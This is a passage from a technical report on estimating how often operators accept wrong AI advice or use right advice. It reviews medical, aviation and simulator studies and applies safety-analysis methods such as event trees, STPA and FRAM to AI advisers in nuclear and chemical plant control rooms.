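Suppose 100 operators receive the same wrong diagnosis from an adviser. Before they saw it, 70 had the right diagnosis and 30 had already made the adviser's mistake. Of the 70, 42 keep their diagnosis and 28 switch to the adviser's. The value of 1 − q is therefore 28/70, or 40%. It excludes the other 30 operators because they would have failed without the advice. A researcher who includes them might report that 58% adopted wrong advice, since 58 operators end with the adviser's diagnosis.

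The rate of adopting right advice is misleading in a similar way. If 70 of 100 operators already agree with right advice and 12 of the other 30 switch to it, 82% end up with the adviser's answer, but *r* is only 0.4.

Experimenters can measure *q* and *r* directly by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice. But people who have already committed to an answer may defend it, so they may resist all advice more than an operator whose screen shows a diagnosis immediately.

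Some researchers instead have each person judge the same case twice, once with advice and once without. Every change of mind then looks like an effect of the advice, and experts often change their minds. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) re-examined a British trial of this kind. The same reader gave a different recall decision for the same mammogram about 28% of the time.

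The remaining option is to compare separate groups. Let R₀ be the share of people who are right without advice and R₁ the share who are right with it. Then

q ≈ R₁/R₀, on cases where the advice is wrong

r ≈ (R₁ − R₀)/(1 − R₀), on cases where the advice is right

The first estimate assumes that wrong advice never leads anyone to the right answer, and the second assumes that nobody abandons a right answer after right advice. The event tree gives these two paths a probability of zero. The groups also have to be equally good at the task.

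### Hard questions and aircraft

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested advice on questions where the AI's confidence was lowest. The questions covered science, long texts, factual searches and signs of deception by an AI assistant. Forty-six non-experts saw the two most likely answers from the model GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation, before answering. They adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong.

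It would be easy to read the 61% as 1 − q, but nobody recorded what these people thought beforehand. A comparison with people who had no help shows how far off that reading would be:

| | Questions | Right without help | Right with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% |

On the questions that the AI got wrong, only about 19% of people would have been right by themselves, so at most a third of the adoptions can have replaced a right answer. Accuracy rose slightly, perhaps by chance or because the second suggestion was sometimes right. Xu and colleagues call the pattern overreliance. Participants did accept wrong answers, but most of those who did would have been wrong anyway. The first row is more useful here and gives an *r* of about 0.31.

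Another experiment recorded all three items but used the wrong denominator. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Each participant had to decide ten times, within seconds, whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. A human analyst or an AI then gave a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and the participant could change their answer.

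On the easier half of the trials, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These appear to be percentages of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between participants, which gave 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Even these figures underestimate 1 − *q*, because they include people whose first answer was wrong. With two possible answers, those people already agreed with the wrong advice and had no reason to switch. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate as in practice, *q* was about 0.89 for cadets and 0.65 for the public.

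The paper also reports that cadets rejected right advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%, and concludes that people reject right advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. But only about half the trials had right advice, so these figures would mean that people rejected nearly 90% of it. The count probably includes everyone who kept an answer that the advice had confirmed, so it can't be used to estimate *r*.

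Cadets switched almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way (8.5% against 4.6%). The public made no such distinction. Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but the two groups also differed in nationality, skill at the task and the year of the survey.

### Physicians who could check the sources

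The clearest direct measurement of both parameters comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 questions each. Each physician first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physician judged whether each source supported that answer, then kept or changed the original choice. The wrong advice consisted of the model's own mistakes, not planted errors.

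The published counts fill all four combinations of first answer and advice:

| First answer | Advice | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 473 | 467 |
| right | wrong | 48 | 31 |
| wrong | right | 171 | 110 |
| wrong | wrong | 44 | 0 |

The second row gives *q* = 31/48 = 0.65, and the third gives *r* = 110/171 = 0.64. Their sum is 1.29, so these physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They did so better than the people in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, where the sum was 1.14. The estimate of *q* is uncertain because it is based on 48 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 0.78.

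The other two rows test assumptions in the event tree. As the tree assumes, nobody reached the right answer when both the first answer and the advice were wrong. But in 6 of 473 cases (1.3%), physicians abandoned a right answer that the model had confirmed, a rate high enough to matter for operators who rarely err.

The model's errors were also correlated with the physicians'. The model was wrong on 9% of the questions that physicians had answered correctly and 20% of those they had got wrong. Both were wrong in 6.0% of decisions, compared with 3.7% if their errors had been independent. The physicians gave their first answers before seeing the model's, so the model cannot have caused the correlation by influencing them, and presumably some questions were hard for both.

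The links to sources changed how physicians used the advice:

| Physician's view of the sources | r | q |
|---|---|---|
| at least one supports the advice | 0.77 (93 of 121) | 0.35 (8 of 23) |
| none supports it | 0.34 (17 of 50) | 0.92 (23 of 25) |

Physicians who saw support for the advice in the sources accepted more good advice, but they also gave up most of their right answers when the advice was wrong. The sources were still a useful cue, since when physicians' answers differed from the advice, they found support for 71% of the right advice and only 48% of the wrong advice.

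Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already doubted the first answer may have been more inclined to see support for a different one, so that doubt may explain some of the difference. The experiment also required everyone to judge the sources. A busy physician might skip that step, and *q* could well be lower as a result.

### When the computer marks nothing

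Alberdi and colleagues discovered by accident that when a computer marks suspicious areas in breast screening, the absence of a mark can mislead readers. They were collecting data for the reliability model that Strigini and colleagues had built, and needed more examples of cancers that the computer had missed.

The set of 60 cases included 30 cancers. The computer had missed 20 of these, marking either the wrong place or nothing. Twenty professional readers who had used the system before examined the set with the computer's marks. They recalled so few of the patients with cancer that the researchers gave the same films to 19 other readers, without the marks, to find out whether the cases were simply hard.

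| Cancers | Recalled without computer | Recalled with computer | Estimated q |
|---|---|---|---|
| computer marked the cancer | 90% | 81% | not applicable |
| computer marked only other places | 66% | 53% | 0.80 |
| computer marked nothing | 46% | 21% | 0.46 |

The difficulty of the cases was only part of the explanation. Six cancers were probably invisible on the films, and leaving them out raises the estimates of *q* to 0.82 for misplaced marks and 0.61 for no marks. Having no marks still did more harm than having misplaced ones. The computer placed about two marks on an average case, most of them on harmless features, so a film with no marks stood out as apparently safe.

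Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The readers with the computer recalled fewer patients in every category, including those whose cancers it had marked correctly, though that difference could be due to chance. These readers may have been less inclined to recall patients in general, in which case these values of *q* are too low.

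Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, avoided the problem of unequal groups by reanalysing the original British trial, in which 50 readers had each examined 180 cases twice, once with the computer's marks and once without. The trial had found no significant average effect. They classified a decision as aided if the reader recalled a patient with cancer only when using the computer, and as hindered if the reader did so only without it.

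The average combined effects in opposite directions. The computer raised the share of patients recalled by 1.6 percentage points when the 44 less skilled readers judged the 45 easier cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points when the six most skilled readers judged the 15 harder ones. The computer had correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the harder ones, so it was least reliable on the cancers that readers needed help with.

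The second result is fragile. It amounts to about 13 decisions by six people, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. They also selected the six because they did well without the computer, and some of that success may have been luck that would not recur. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck explains the decline, because they found no statistically significant relation between overall skill and the share of cancers recalled, but the relation was close to significant (p = 0.08). Still, the finding shows that an average effect of zero is not evidence that people ignore the advice.

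### Deliberately wrong advice in medicine

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that an AI product had suggested how suspicious each mammogram was. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

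| Radiologists' experience | Right after right suggestion | Right after wrong suggestion | Lowest plausible q |
|---|---|---|---|
| little | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| moderate | 81% | 25% | 0.31 |
| long | 82% | 46% | 0.55 |

The last column divides the second percentage by the first. The result is a lower limit because some radiologists would probably have been right less often without the right suggestions. The comparison also assumes that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others. Long experience protected the radiologists, but wrong suggestions still more than doubled their error rate.

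Experience had a similar effect in other experiments. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a much larger difference between two levels of training, but tested only 20 radiology residents, who read written descriptions instead of images.

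Evidence is poor that explaining the advice protects people when it is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* reports a similar result from 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who judged whether patients were heading for an emergency. Badly wrong predictions made their decisions much worse, even when the data they were shown contradicted the predictions.

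Many of these results cannot be converted into *q*. The Ohio State team expresses the harm as a degradation of "over 100%", which can't be a change in a probability. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites an experiment with 223 health professionals in which right advice made a right decision ten times as probable. Unless fewer than 10% were right without advice, that figure must refer to odds. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which a language model swayed physicians' diagnoses even when it was wrong, which establishes the direction of the effect but not its size.

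A medical trial can also have too few AI errors to show much about how people respond to them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared pathologists' diagnoses of lung samples with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted 12 in which a pathologist adopted its error and lost accuracy as a result. *q* was 0.90 if the pathologists would have been right in all 120 without the model, and 0.80 if they would have been right in only half. The overall harm was tiny because the model was rarely wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how the pathologists would cope with a worse one.

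Trials of language models as general assistants suggest that *r* is often low. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Physicians evidently leave some good advice unused, but readers can tell how much only if the researchers also publish the physicians' initial opinions.

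*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) used a design that would suit a control room. Clinicians faced 12 simulated emergencies: three without AI support, three in which the AI only organised the information, and six in which it also recommended an action. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Comparing the last two conditions separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a better display. Lee and colleagues also had to separate these effects in their model of a reactor control room.

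### Chemical plants and reactors

Experiments in simulated control rooms have a more relevant setting, but they have mostly tested whether a support system helps on average. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people manage faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with an AI recommender and others without. The recommender combined an influence diagram, a network that represents possible actions and their uncertain results as the plant changes, with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions on the simulated plant. Joseph Mietkiewicz, a member of the team, had described the influence diagram in earlier papers.

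The recommender improved performance and reduced workload, but Abbas and colleagues warn that it may also have reduced participants' awareness of the plant's condition and encouraged over-reliance. Reduced awareness would do little harm when the advice was right, but it would lower *q*, because an operator who has lost track of the plant is less likely to notice bad advice. Comparing average performance with and without the recommender gives estimates of F and *h* but cannot show whether this happened.

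*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment with a simulated formaldehyde plant that could isolate the benefit of an AI adviser. Four groups of 23 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, worked with different levels of support. The first group received unsorted alarms, while the fourth had the AI adviser in addition to the other aids. To measure the AI's benefit, the fourth group should be compared with people who already have sorted alarms and on-screen procedures.

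Some empirical data on AI exist for nuclear plants if older expert systems count as AI. In that case, the April 2026 statement that there are none, which also appears in the online summary *Report 5*, is too broad. In 1991, researchers at the Halden project in Norway gave operators a rule-based diagnostic program on a full reactor simulator. According to *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*, the operators' diagnoses improved, and they searched more directly and narrowly than operators without the program. A narrow search saves time if the program is right, but it makes the operator less likely to find contrary evidence if the program is wrong.

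*A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system* (Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee, 1994) also found that, in a nuclear simulation, operators with support were better at diagnosing multiple failures and faults they had not practised. In such cases *h* is likely to be high, so right advice can correct more errors. In a later experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, summarised by Abbas and colleagues, a system that helped 32 graduate students choose the right nuclear procedure cut both errors and decision time by 25%.

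These experiments compare people with and without support. So far, no reactor-simulator experiment seems to have included deliberately wrong AI advice and recorded first judgements, so the statement still appears to hold for *q* and *r*.

### Measured and missing values

| Parameter | Evidence from other settings | Missing for a reactor crew |
|---|---|---|
| *q* after an explicit wrong recommendation | 0.65 for physicians (Chanda and colleagues); at least 0.25 to 0.55 for radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | any direct measurement |
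| *q* when the adviser is wrongly silent | 0.46 to 0.61 for mammogram readers (Alberdi and colleagues) | any direct measurement |
| *r* | 0.64 for physicians (Chanda and colleagues); about 0.31 for lay people (Xu and colleagues) | any direct measurement |
| right judgement abandoned after right advice | 1.3% for physicians (Chanda and colleagues) | a rate for crews, and a group that reconsiders without advice |
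| person and adviser both wrong | 6.0% of physicians' decisions, against 3.7% if independent (Chanda and colleagues) | the same accidents given to crews and to the adviser separately |
| *h* | simulator records of diagnosis errors | values for the accidents in which the adviser would be used |

The last row is the easiest to fill. *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (Jung, 2024) uses simulator data to study how long crews take to diagnose events and what errors they make. The table omits *a*, which depends on the particular adviser.

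### From the clinic to the control room

Trained crews may resist wrong advice better than the people in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result, or experts doing tasks unlike their usual work. The four that found no automation bias, and the three with the weakest evidence for it, all had experts doing realistic tasks. Crews are also accountable for their decisions, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links accountability, among other factors, to the size of the bias.

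But mammogram readers and radiologists are professionals too, and wrong advice affected them strongly in tasks close to their usual work. Being able to check the advice may matter more than being a professional. A reactor crew can check it against instruments and procedures, while a radiologist looking at a faint shadow has little else to consult. However, if an instrument fails during an accident, the crew may lose that check. Long service does not guarantee skill in severe accidents either, since most operators have experienced them only in a simulator.

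The amount of wrong advice also differs. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions after the first ten wrong, Kahn and colleagues made about half wrong, and Alberdi's readers saw a set in which the computer had missed two-thirds of the cancers. A useful adviser in a control room would be wrong far less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with variable ones. Experiments with many planted errors may therefore overstate *q*, at least when participants notice the errors.

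Students can sometimes stand in for operators. The NRC worked with the University of Central Florida on simplified reactor tasks for students, an approach that *Novices as models of expert operators* calls "equal but different". The NRC then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators on a full simulator. The programme studied common control room tasks and the workload they create. Students and operators may still respond differently to a mistaken diagnosis, because operators have more knowledge with which to reject it. All the experiments that yield *q* or *r* tested individuals, whereas a crew can argue about the advice, or all believe it because they share a screen.

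The direction of the effects should carry over to crews. Wrong advice and false reassurance can turn right judgements into wrong ones, even among experts, and people often do not use good advice. The numbers only give a range. With the physicians' values of *q* and *r*, an adviser to an operator with h = 0.02 can be wrong in up to 3.6% of accidents before it does more harm than good. The values for physicians who found no support in the sources raise this limit to 8%. Combining the least experienced radiologists' lower limit for *q* with the lay participants' *r* reduces it to 0.8%. If an adviser's benefit depends on where the crew falls in this tenfold range, the assessment needs an experiment with crews.

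Such an experiment would be large. To estimate a *q* of about 0.65 to within five percentage points, researchers need about 350 decisions in which a crew was right at first and then received wrong advice. They would need more if the same crews took part repeatedly, since one crew's decisions tend to be alike. Researchers can create these cases by planting errors in the advice, but estimating *r* requires cases in which the crew's first judgement is wrong, and they cannot plant those. If crews err in 2% of accidents, it would take 17,500 trials to produce 350 such cases. Harder accidents, such as those with a failed instrument, would produce them in fewer trials, but the resulting *r* would apply only to accidents of that kind.

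## Whether the probabilities hold as people adapt

Suppose researchers ran the experiment with crews and obtained good values of *q* and *r*. An analyst who put those values into the event tree would still rely on three premises:

1. The person's failure and the AI's failure are separate events that the analyst can identify.
2. Probabilities measured in a trial apply in service.
3. The probabilities stay fixed when the AI, the workload or the person's experience changes.

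### Accidents in which nothing failed

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Leveson (2026) uses the case in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* to argue that safety engineers pay too much attention to failed parts. Operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. It reacted and produced gas. When liquid in a nearby vessel rose too high, an automatic device closed the outlet to keep the liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns waste gas. Closing the outlet also trapped the gas in the reactor, and the pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it.

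The automatic device and the valves worked as designed. The catalyst's composition had changed over the years, and nobody had repeated the tests that once showed it to be safe.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) conclude in the *STPA Handbook* that engineers can study a system part by part only if the parts work independently, behave the same alone as together, and do not affect each other through feedback loops. They add that failures must be random to have probabilities, and that the failures of software and people are not random.

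An advised decision can violate these conditions. Suppose the pump in the small cooling plant has failed and one operator asks an AI how to restart it. The AI gives correct instructions, the operator follows them, and the valve that would have saved the vessel stays shut. Another operator asks the same AI how to get water into the vessel, and it recommends opening the valve. The probability of wrong advice, *a*, therefore depends partly on the operator, and testing the AI alone on a fixed list of questions can't measure it.

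This objection affects the measurements more than the arithmetic. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities holds for any two events, however strongly they influence each other. A PSA can also include accidents in which nothing broke. Advice can count as wrong even if the AI worked as intended, and EUROCONTROL's contingency tree included collisions in which all the equipment worked. An event tree for Moerdijk could have had a branch for an outlet that closes while gas is forming, but the analysts would have had to imagine a reaction they thought impossible.

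A program that always gives the same output for the same input still fails with some frequency, because the situations in which it is used vary. That frequency depends on the mix of situations, so an analyst cannot assume that a frequency measured in a trial will hold in a plant.

### One advised decision in STPA and FRAM

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls the process and what feedback each controller receives. Next they look for unsafe control actions and write scenarios that explain how each could occur. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) classes an action as unsafe if it is missing, incorrect, mistimed or of the wrong duration. Analysts can also model what the operator knows and intends,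 as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains.

In the small plant, the operator controls the valve and the AI influences the operator. An STPA of the advice to open the valve might find these scenarios:

| Problem | Unsafe advice | How it could arise with no failed part |
|---|---|---|
| missing | the AI does not mention the valve | the operator asked only about the pump |
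| incorrect | the AI recommends opening the valve while someone is repairing the pipe | the AI receives maintenance records only at the end of each shift |
| mistimed | the AI recommends opening the valve after the vessel has overheated | the AI waits for a second reading to confirm the first |
| wrong duration | the AI withdraws the advice too early, and the operator closes the valve | the temperature has begun to fall |

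Each scenario suggests a design rule, such as mentioning the valve whenever the pump delivers no water, no matter what the operator asked. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that errors in timing and duration may be particularly hard to manage, because people and AI can work at very different speeds.

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) describes work as a network of functions, such as diagnosing a fault or opening a valve. Each function has an input and an output, and may also depend on preconditions, resources, controls and time. Analysts ask how each function normally varies and whether several small variations could combine. In the small plant, the AI might answer a minute late because many alarms have sounded at once. The operator has learned to wait for it, and the valve turns slowly in cold weather. Together,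 these delays could use up the time available even though nothing has failed.

Hollnagel holds that successes and failures arise from the same everyday adjustments. He calls this view Safety-II, and Leveson (2020) discusses it in *Safety III*. Waiting for the AI is one of these adjustments, because it saves effort on most days.

Neither method estimates how often a failure will occur. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls keep a system within safe limits, not by the probability of failure. STPA can therefore show that the AI might omit the valve, but not whether this happens often enough to outweigh the AI's help in other accidents.

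Both methods can still help an analyst find branches that are missing from the event tree. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more. Leveson is more cautious in a 2026 paper, saying that few scientific comparisons exist and that the published ones have weaknesses. The paper does describe a fertiliser plant where an expert team searched for hazards with HAZOP, a standard method that looks for deviations from intended operation. The team listed 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

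### From a trial to service

Asking operators what they would do cannot replace a trial, even though trial participants know they are being watched. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) cites cockpit experiments in which pilots said that a false automated alert would not make them shut down an engine, but then shut it down in the simulator. An analyst who based *q* on such answers would overestimate it.

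Even a realistic trial can give the wrong *q* if researchers plant wrong advice at random, because a real AI makes more of its errors in hard cases. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Easy accidents (90%) | Hard accidents (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| advice is wrong | 1% | 20% |
| operator fails after wrong advice | 30% | 80% |
| operator fails after right advice | 1% | 30% |

A trial with randomly planted errors would find that operators fail after 35% of wrong advice (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8). In service they would fail after 64%, because about two-thirds of the wrong advice comes in hard accidents. An analyst who used the trial's 35% would miss almost half of the failures that follow wrong advice. Researchers can avoid this mistake by reporting results separately for easy and hard accidents, if they can tell them apart.

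Trials also tend to be short, so they measure people who are new to the AI, whereas operators in a plant may use it for years.

### A better adviser and a worse result

Over those years the AI may improve, and operators who rarely catch it making an error may check it less. The next table applies the formula for F to an operator with h = 0.02, who without advice would fail in 200 of 10,000 accidents. All the values are invented.

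| | a | q | r | Operator misled | Operator's own error remains | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at installation | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 49 | 105 | 154 |
| better AI, same checking | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 20 | 102 | 122 |
| better AI, less checking | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 98 | 102 | 200 |
| better AI, less checking, more good advice accepted | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 98 | 63 | 161 |

The upgrade removes 60% of the AI's errors and should reduce failures from 154 to 122. If *q* then falls to 0.5, failures rise to 200, and the operators do no better than without advice. The last row is perhaps more realistic, because people who check less probably also accept more good advice, but its result is still worse than the one at installation.

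With *r* unchanged, the gain disappears once operators accept 27% of wrong advice instead of 10%. But a sufficiently accurate AI can make up for any loss of checking. If operators followed every recommendation, F would equal *a*, so an AI that was wrong in fewer than 1.5% of accidents would outperform the original arrangement. The danger is greatest when an AI is accurate enough for people to trust it but still needs their checks to be safe.

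Operators may also lose skill, which raises *h*. Take an adviser with a = 0.01 and operators with q = r = 0.5. If *h* rises from 0.02 to 0.05, F doubles from 0.015 to 0.030, but the risk ratio F/h improves from 0.75 to 0.60 because *h* has grown even more. An assessor who tested today's operators without the AI would conclude that the AI had become more valuable, although accidents now end in failure twice as often. Assessors should instead compare against operators who have kept their skills.

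*Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) describes how systems in general can drift into a high-risk state through a series of adaptations, without anyone deciding to take more risk. Skogstad and colleagues raised a similar difficulty for human reliability analysis, because operators who supervise an AI gradually stop making the decisions themselves.

### Reliance in slow safety review

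Stein examines this drift among people who review safety documents, such as regulators who assess a plant's PSA. AI tools can summarise an application, compare it with the requirements and flag anomalies. Reviewers work over months, so they have time to check. Several people usually look at the same material, and they have to put their reasons in writing.

Stein argues that slow work brings its own risks. Reviewers get used to a reliable tool and begin to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. When documents are long and technical, reviewers have a strong incentive to accept the AI's summary. Staff who no longer do routine checks lose the skill to recognise when the AI has done them badly. Each reviewer may also assume that someone else has checked the output.

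Several layers of review offer less protection than they seem to when responsibility is diffuse. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of missing a flaw that the AI did not flag. All three miss it one time in eight if they check independently, but half the time if two of them rely on the third's check. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had missed.

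Organisations can also teach people to rely on a system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, after the system wrongly classified them as threats. According to the analysis that Stein cites, training had not stressed checking the system's classifications independently.

Stein's warning that oversight at the start may not predict oversight two years later is a plausible hypothesis. Stein calls the argument anticipatory and has no data from nuclear review. Much of the supporting evidence comes from short experiments. In one, medical residents' accuracy in reading electrocardiograms fell from 57% to 48% when the computer's interpretation was deliberately wrong. This shows that people accept wrong output, but not that they accept more of it after two years.

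Organisations could test whether reviewers become careless over time by tracking how often they change the AI's conclusions and what share of deliberately inserted errors they catch. The share of errors caught is the better measure, because reviewers might also make fewer changes if the AI has improved.

### The competence shadow

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, offers a mathematical model of a similar problem among engineers who use AI to find hazards. The "shadow" consists of the hazards that engineers fail to consider because of what the AI has shown them. Four effects reduce an engineer's ability to find what the AI missed, and the model multiplies them:

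| Effect | Share of ability that remains |
|---|---|
| the AI's categories limit what the engineer thinks of | 0.8 |
| checking the AI's list leaves less time for independent search | 0.3 |
| the engineer drops findings that the AI did not make | 0.7 |
| managers shorten the schedule | 0.6 |

The product, *s*, is about 0.10. If an engineer working alone finds a share *x* of all safety issues and the AI finds a share *y*, an engineer who starts from the AI's list ends up with

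y + (1 − y) × s × x

With x = 0.85 and y = 0.65, this is 0.68. The engineer would have found 85% of the issues alone, so in this model the AI makes the analysis worse. It helps only if

y ≥ x(1 − s)/(1 − sx)

which is 0.84 here. Siddique gives the threshold as 0.74, but that figure does not follow from the paper's own formula.

The model compares four ways of working:

| Arrangement | Issues found |
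|---|---|
| an engineer reviews the AI's list | 68% |
| three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their results | 88% |
| the AI only helps with documents and formatting | 84% |
| an engineer finishes first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique compares all four with the 85% that one engineer finds alone. This is misleading for the team of three, because almost all of its benefit comes from the extra engineers. Setting the AI's contribution to zero in the formula lowers that team's result only from 87.9% to 87.8%.

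Nobody has tested these results. The formulas follow from the assumptions, and Siddique did not measure the four factors but chose them as plausible illustrations. The most important assumption is the size of *s*, the chance that an engineer who would have found a hazard alone still finds it when the AI has not listed it. It plays the same role as *q*, but for hazards the AI misses. Alberdi and colleagues' mammogram data gave values of 0.46 to 0.61 when the computer gave no prompt, far above the 0.10 in Siddique's example. With those values, the engineer and the AI would find 79% to 83% of the issues. This is still below the 85% the engineer would find alone, but the harm is much smaller than the example suggests. The engineer would do equally well with or without the AI if *s* were about two-thirds.

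The model also keeps the four factors constant, although Siddique expects them to change. The shadow may be strong while the AI is new, weaken as engineers learn its limits, and return as they become complacent. Managers could also strengthen it. They may shorten the schedule after seeing the AI produce a draft in minutes, then shorten it again because the missed hazards do not appear in the finished document.

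### Measuring the probabilities again

Modellers can respond to drift by estimating the probabilities again as data arrive. D’Souza and Cheng (2026), in *Causal Machine Learning for Risk Informed Decision Making in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, propose a cycle in which programs look for causal relations in plant data, experts review them, and analysts update the PSA. They distinguish the probability of a failure *after* some event from its probability if somebody *made* that event happen. The second quantity averages over the background conditions *z*:

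p(failure if X is set to x) = Σ p(failure given x and z) × p(z)

This calculation gave 35% for randomly planted wrong advice, while the ordinary conditional probability was 64%. A PSA of the plant as it currently operates needs the 64% figure. To predict the effect of changing the AI, an analyst needs to know separately how operators respond in easy accidents and in hard ones.

D'Souza and Cheng demonstrated the distinction on simulated data about a pump. The system failed in 42% of cases where the pump had failed and in 5% of the others, but harsh operating conditions made both kinds of failure more likely, so pump failure did not cause the whole difference. The example does not involve an AI adviser or data from a real plant.

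Real accidents are too rare to reveal a change in *q*, so a plant would have to insert wrong advice into simulator training. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 0.9 to 0.7, it would need about 60 such decisions before the fall and 60 after it. Regular tests would also help keep *q* high. According to Stein, pilots rely less blindly on automation if their training includes deliberate failures, although the bias does not disappear. The measured value would therefore apply only as long as the plant continued the tests.

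### Event trees that run in time

In an ordinary event tree, the analyst fixes the branches and probabilities in advance. Dynamic PSA instead simulates the accident as it unfolds. In a dynamic event tree, the simulation adds a branch whenever equipment may fail or a person may act, and the probabilities can depend on the time and the state of the plant.

This matters for advice because people can change their minds. Suppose 40% of operators in the small plant accept wrong advice at first, and every five minutes a fifth of those who still believe it change their minds. If they have 20 minutes to open the valve, they get three chances to reconsider, and 20% fail (0.4 × 0.8³). If they have only eight minutes, they get one chance, and 32% fail. The effective *q* is 0.80 in the slow accident and 0.68 in the fast one, even though the operators behave the same way in both. A dynamic tree can calculate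 both values from the same description of behaviour.

*Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024) says that most nuclear PSA still uses static trees, calls dynamic methods a promising complement, and mentions one recent application in regulation. That application shows that regulators can use dynamic methods, but not that anyone has a dynamic model of an operator with an AI adviser. These methods also deal with changes during one accident, so to represent habits that form over years, the analyst has to rerun the tree with new values, which somebody has to measure.

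### Networks of operator awareness

*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) models how well operators understand what is happening during an accident. It uses a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the same network at successive points in time and links each copy to the next. Chen, Jia and colleagues chose 11 performance-shaping factors from 212 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants, and set the network's probabilities partly by expert judgement. Skin sensors and eye trackers supplied data on changes in stress and attention.

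They tested the network on a simulated steam generator tube rupture with 41 participants, 33 of them licensed operators. The calculated probability that operators understood the situation fell from 0.778 to 0.762 over the accident. At four points, the calculated values were within about 2% of scores from questions about the state of the plant. (The paper says that the simulation stopped for these questions only twice, so the origin of the other two scores is unclear.)

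The agreement is weak evidence for the network because the scores hardly changed, falling from 0.791 to 0.778 between the first and last of the four points. A model that kept awareness constant at 0.776 would have matched the scores more closely overall than the network did.

The network also assumes that the relations between its factors stay the same over time, which is another form of the premise that probabilities are fixed. Stress can rise during the accident, but a given level of stress always has the same effect. The network does not include an AI adviser, and its automation scale gives the best rating to high automation with human oversight. It therefore cannot represent the possibility that operators may rely on automation too much.

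### An assistant that monitors the operator

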